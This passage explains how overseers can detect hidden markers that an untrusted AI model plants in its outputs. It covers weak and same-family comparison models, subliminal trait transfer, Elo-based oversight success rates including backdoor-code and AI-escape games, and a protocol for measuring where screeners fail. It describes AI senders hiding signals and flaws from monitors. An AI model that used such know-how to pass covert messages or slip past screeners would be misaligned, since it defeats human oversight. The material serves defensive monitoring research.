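If the overseer uses a small model for the comparison itself, that model's weakness causes a different problem. In another experiment, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote its reasoning on mathematics and other questions, and the comparison model received the same reasoning with some of the words in a simple cipher. When few words were in cipher, the 3-billion-parameter model benefited more from the reasoning than the 14-billion-parameter model did, so the gap was negative.

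A weak comparison model can create a false gap, but it can also hide a real one because it has more room to improve. Suppose the reader answers 70% of questions correctly without the text and 90% with it, a gain of 20 points. A weak model might go from 30% to 75%, a gain of 45 points. The gap, which is the reader's gain minus the weak model's, is then −25 points, even if the weak model can't read part of the text.

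*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* recommends using several comparison models of different ability. A gap that remains when the comparison model is highly capable is better evidence of hidden content than one that appears only with weak models. But the overseer has less reason to trust a comparison model that is as capable as the reader.

### Models from the sender's own family

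A model related to the sender may be better at interpreting the sender's messages than a stronger model is. Untrained versions of GPT-4.1 seemed to have this advantage over GPT-5 in the cipher experiment, but it was limited. As the researchers raised the number of cipher training examples from 2,000 to 6,000, the trained model's lead grew over every comparison model, including the untrained versions of GPT-4.1.

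Mireshghallah and colleagues found a smaller family effect in detecting machine text. OPT-6.7B detected its own output with an AUROC of 0.91, and other OPT models detected it with 0.87 to 0.89. GPT-Neo-125M, from another developer, reached 0.86, and a GPT-2 model of similar size reached 0.84. The researchers suggest that overlap in training data explains much of this, since OPT and GPT-Neo were trained on the same collection of text and GPT-2 was not.

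In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and retests it. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the cat instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. In some cases, the student says "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

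A person who inspected those lists would see only numbers. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the few positions where the teacher would choose a different token from a model without the trait, and that the effect disappeared when Schrodi's group left those positions out of training. An overseer looking for such a trace therefore benefits more from a copy of the sender without the trait than from a more capable screener, because comparing the sender with the copy can show where their choices differ.

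In the retest, the effect was fragile. The researchers used *LoRA*, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The *rank* sets how many weights are added. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They saw no transfer with Llama 3.1.

The opening instructions mattered just as much. One Qwen student, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training. With no opening instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. In another version, both training and testing used instructions that called the model ChatGPT, and the figure was 97.9%. It fell to 0.9% when the test used Qwen's usual instructions. An overseer who tests a model under instructions other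 than the ones it normally runs with could easily miss this kind of influence.

Subliminal learning is weak evidence about planted markers, because it requires the student model to train on the data, and the shop's reviewing copy only reads the submissions. Subliminal learning would become a more direct concern if the shop fine-tuned the reviewer on the sender's past work, which could pass on a preference without any signal in the submissions.

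These findings give the overseer a reason to consider a small model from the sender's family as one of his screeners, but they also weaken the case for trusting it. If common training leads the sender and the reader to the same convention, the small model might follow that convention too. The overseer can test this by adding invented markers to outputs and checking whether the small model reports them as reliably as an unrelated model of similar ability does.

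### Success rates at a stated gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on the capability gap by treating oversight as a game between an untrusted model and a weaker overseer. They used the *Elo* system, which chess players use to convert results into ratings. If the untrusted model has a rating of U in a game and the overseer has O, the overseer's chance of winning is

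p = 1 / (1 + 10^((U − O)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. If the untrusted model is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To connect them with general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat below some minimum general ability, rise in a straight line above it, and level off once a model played as well as the game allows. Models playing a simple counting game followed this pattern.

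For each type of marker, the detection rate should rise along a similar curve as the trusted model becomes more capable, but the rise should start at different levels of ability. A larger model doesn't help when a simple program already finds every marker, as with invisible characters, or when the markers are undetectable without the secret. Ability can matter only for markers between these extremes, such as a name that looks odd only to someone who understands payments.

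Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed with a gap of 400 points in general ability. They allowed the overseer to work in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed. With the best number of stages, the estimates were:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
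| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random in Debate is right half the time, so the figure for that game is less impressive than it looks. All four figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, and none of the games involves markers. In Backdoor Code, the overseer has to find a flaw in how a program behaves, which is probably harder than spotting an odd name.

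In the code game, more capable senders won more often, but mainly because their hidden flaws more often worked as intended. Among the flaws that worked, those from stronger models were no harder for the overseer to notice. A sender's markers may therefore be less subtle than its general ability suggests. The researchers note, however, that the game's flaws were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

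The equations also show why a gap in general ability is not enough to predict success. Let the screener's general ability be g and the sender's g + Δ. If the sender's skill at hiding is a + m(g + Δ) and the screener's skill at finding is b + ng, the difference between them is

(a − b) + mΔ + (m − n)g.

The same gap Δ has different effects at different levels of ability unless the slopes m and n are equal. Suppose a − b = −300, m = 1, n = 0.5 and the gap is 400 points, all invented values. When g is 0 on the chosen scale, the sender is 100 points ahead and the screener wins 36% of the time. When g is 400, the sender is 300 points ahead and the screener wins 15% of the time. An overseer who replaces both models with newer ones can therefore detect less even if the gap between them stays the same.

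### Measuring where a screener fails

The overseer can directly measure how the capability gap affects marker detection by fixing the false-positive rate, varying the screener and the subtlety of the marker, and plotting the true-positive rate. Neither of the two closest studies reports this curve. Engels and colleagues rated models on whole games, and Tailor and colleagues measured how suspicious long hidden messages looked to a monitor.

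An evaluator comparing screeners needs a scale of subtlety that doesn't depend on those screeners. One choice is the marker's surprisal under the sender's own probabilities, estimated from a copy of the sender that has no reason to signal. A high-surprisal marker is rare in the sender's innocent work, so it should be easier to detect. This scale suits single features better than patterns spread over many words, which need a separate test.

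The screeners can be models of several sizes from one family, so that their training differs as little as possible. Each screener needs its own threshold. With 1,999 clean outputs, a threshold at the 20th-highest score gives a false-positive rate of 1% on average. In 95% of such collections, the true rate will be between about 0.6% and 1.5%.

He then inserts harmless invented markers into other clean outputs, using perhaps 100 different markers at each level of subtlety. If the screener catches about half of them, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Using the same marked outputs for every screener makes the comparison more precise, because he can apply McNemar's test to the outputs where two screeners disagree.

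Some outputs should go through the same editing process as the marked outputs, but without receiving a marker. The screener should flag about 1% of these. If it flags many more, it is detecting the editing, and its results on the marked outputs will overstate how well it detects markers.

Invented results at a false-positive rate of 1% might look like this:

| Marker's surprisal under the sender | Small screener | Medium screener | Large screener |
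|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 20 bits | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 16 bits | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 bits | 1% | 1% | 1% |

One reasonable definition of the *failure point* is the subtlety at which a screener catches half the markers. It is 20 bits for the small screener, about 17.8 for the medium one (by linear interpolation between the two nearest results), and 16 for the large one. The 4-bit difference between the small and large screeners means that the large one can still catch half the markers when they are 16 times as common in innocent work. At 4 bits, all three screeners perform no better than chance, so the larger ones have no advantage.

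The overseer should also test whether the intended reader can recognise each marker, by telling a copy of the reader which feature to look for and measuring its accuracy at detecting that feature. A marker that the reader often misses is a poor signal, even if the screener rarely detects it. The most important markers are those that the reader recognises reliably and the screener does not.

To find out why a screener fails, he can repeat the test with different kinds of help:

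| What he changes | What a large improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Adds the sender's clean outputs and other project files | The screener had a poor estimate of what is normal |
| Says which kind of feature to examine, such as names | It had trouble noticing the marker |
| Explains how the feature encodes a verdict | It could not read the marker |
| Uses an equally able model from the sender's family | It lacked knowledge from the sender's training |

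The person running the screener has to set a new threshold after each change, because the change may also alter the scores of clean outputs. If adding project files improves the failure point by 3 bits and using a screener ten times the size improves it by only 1, he should collect more files and keep the small model, which he also has more reason to trust.
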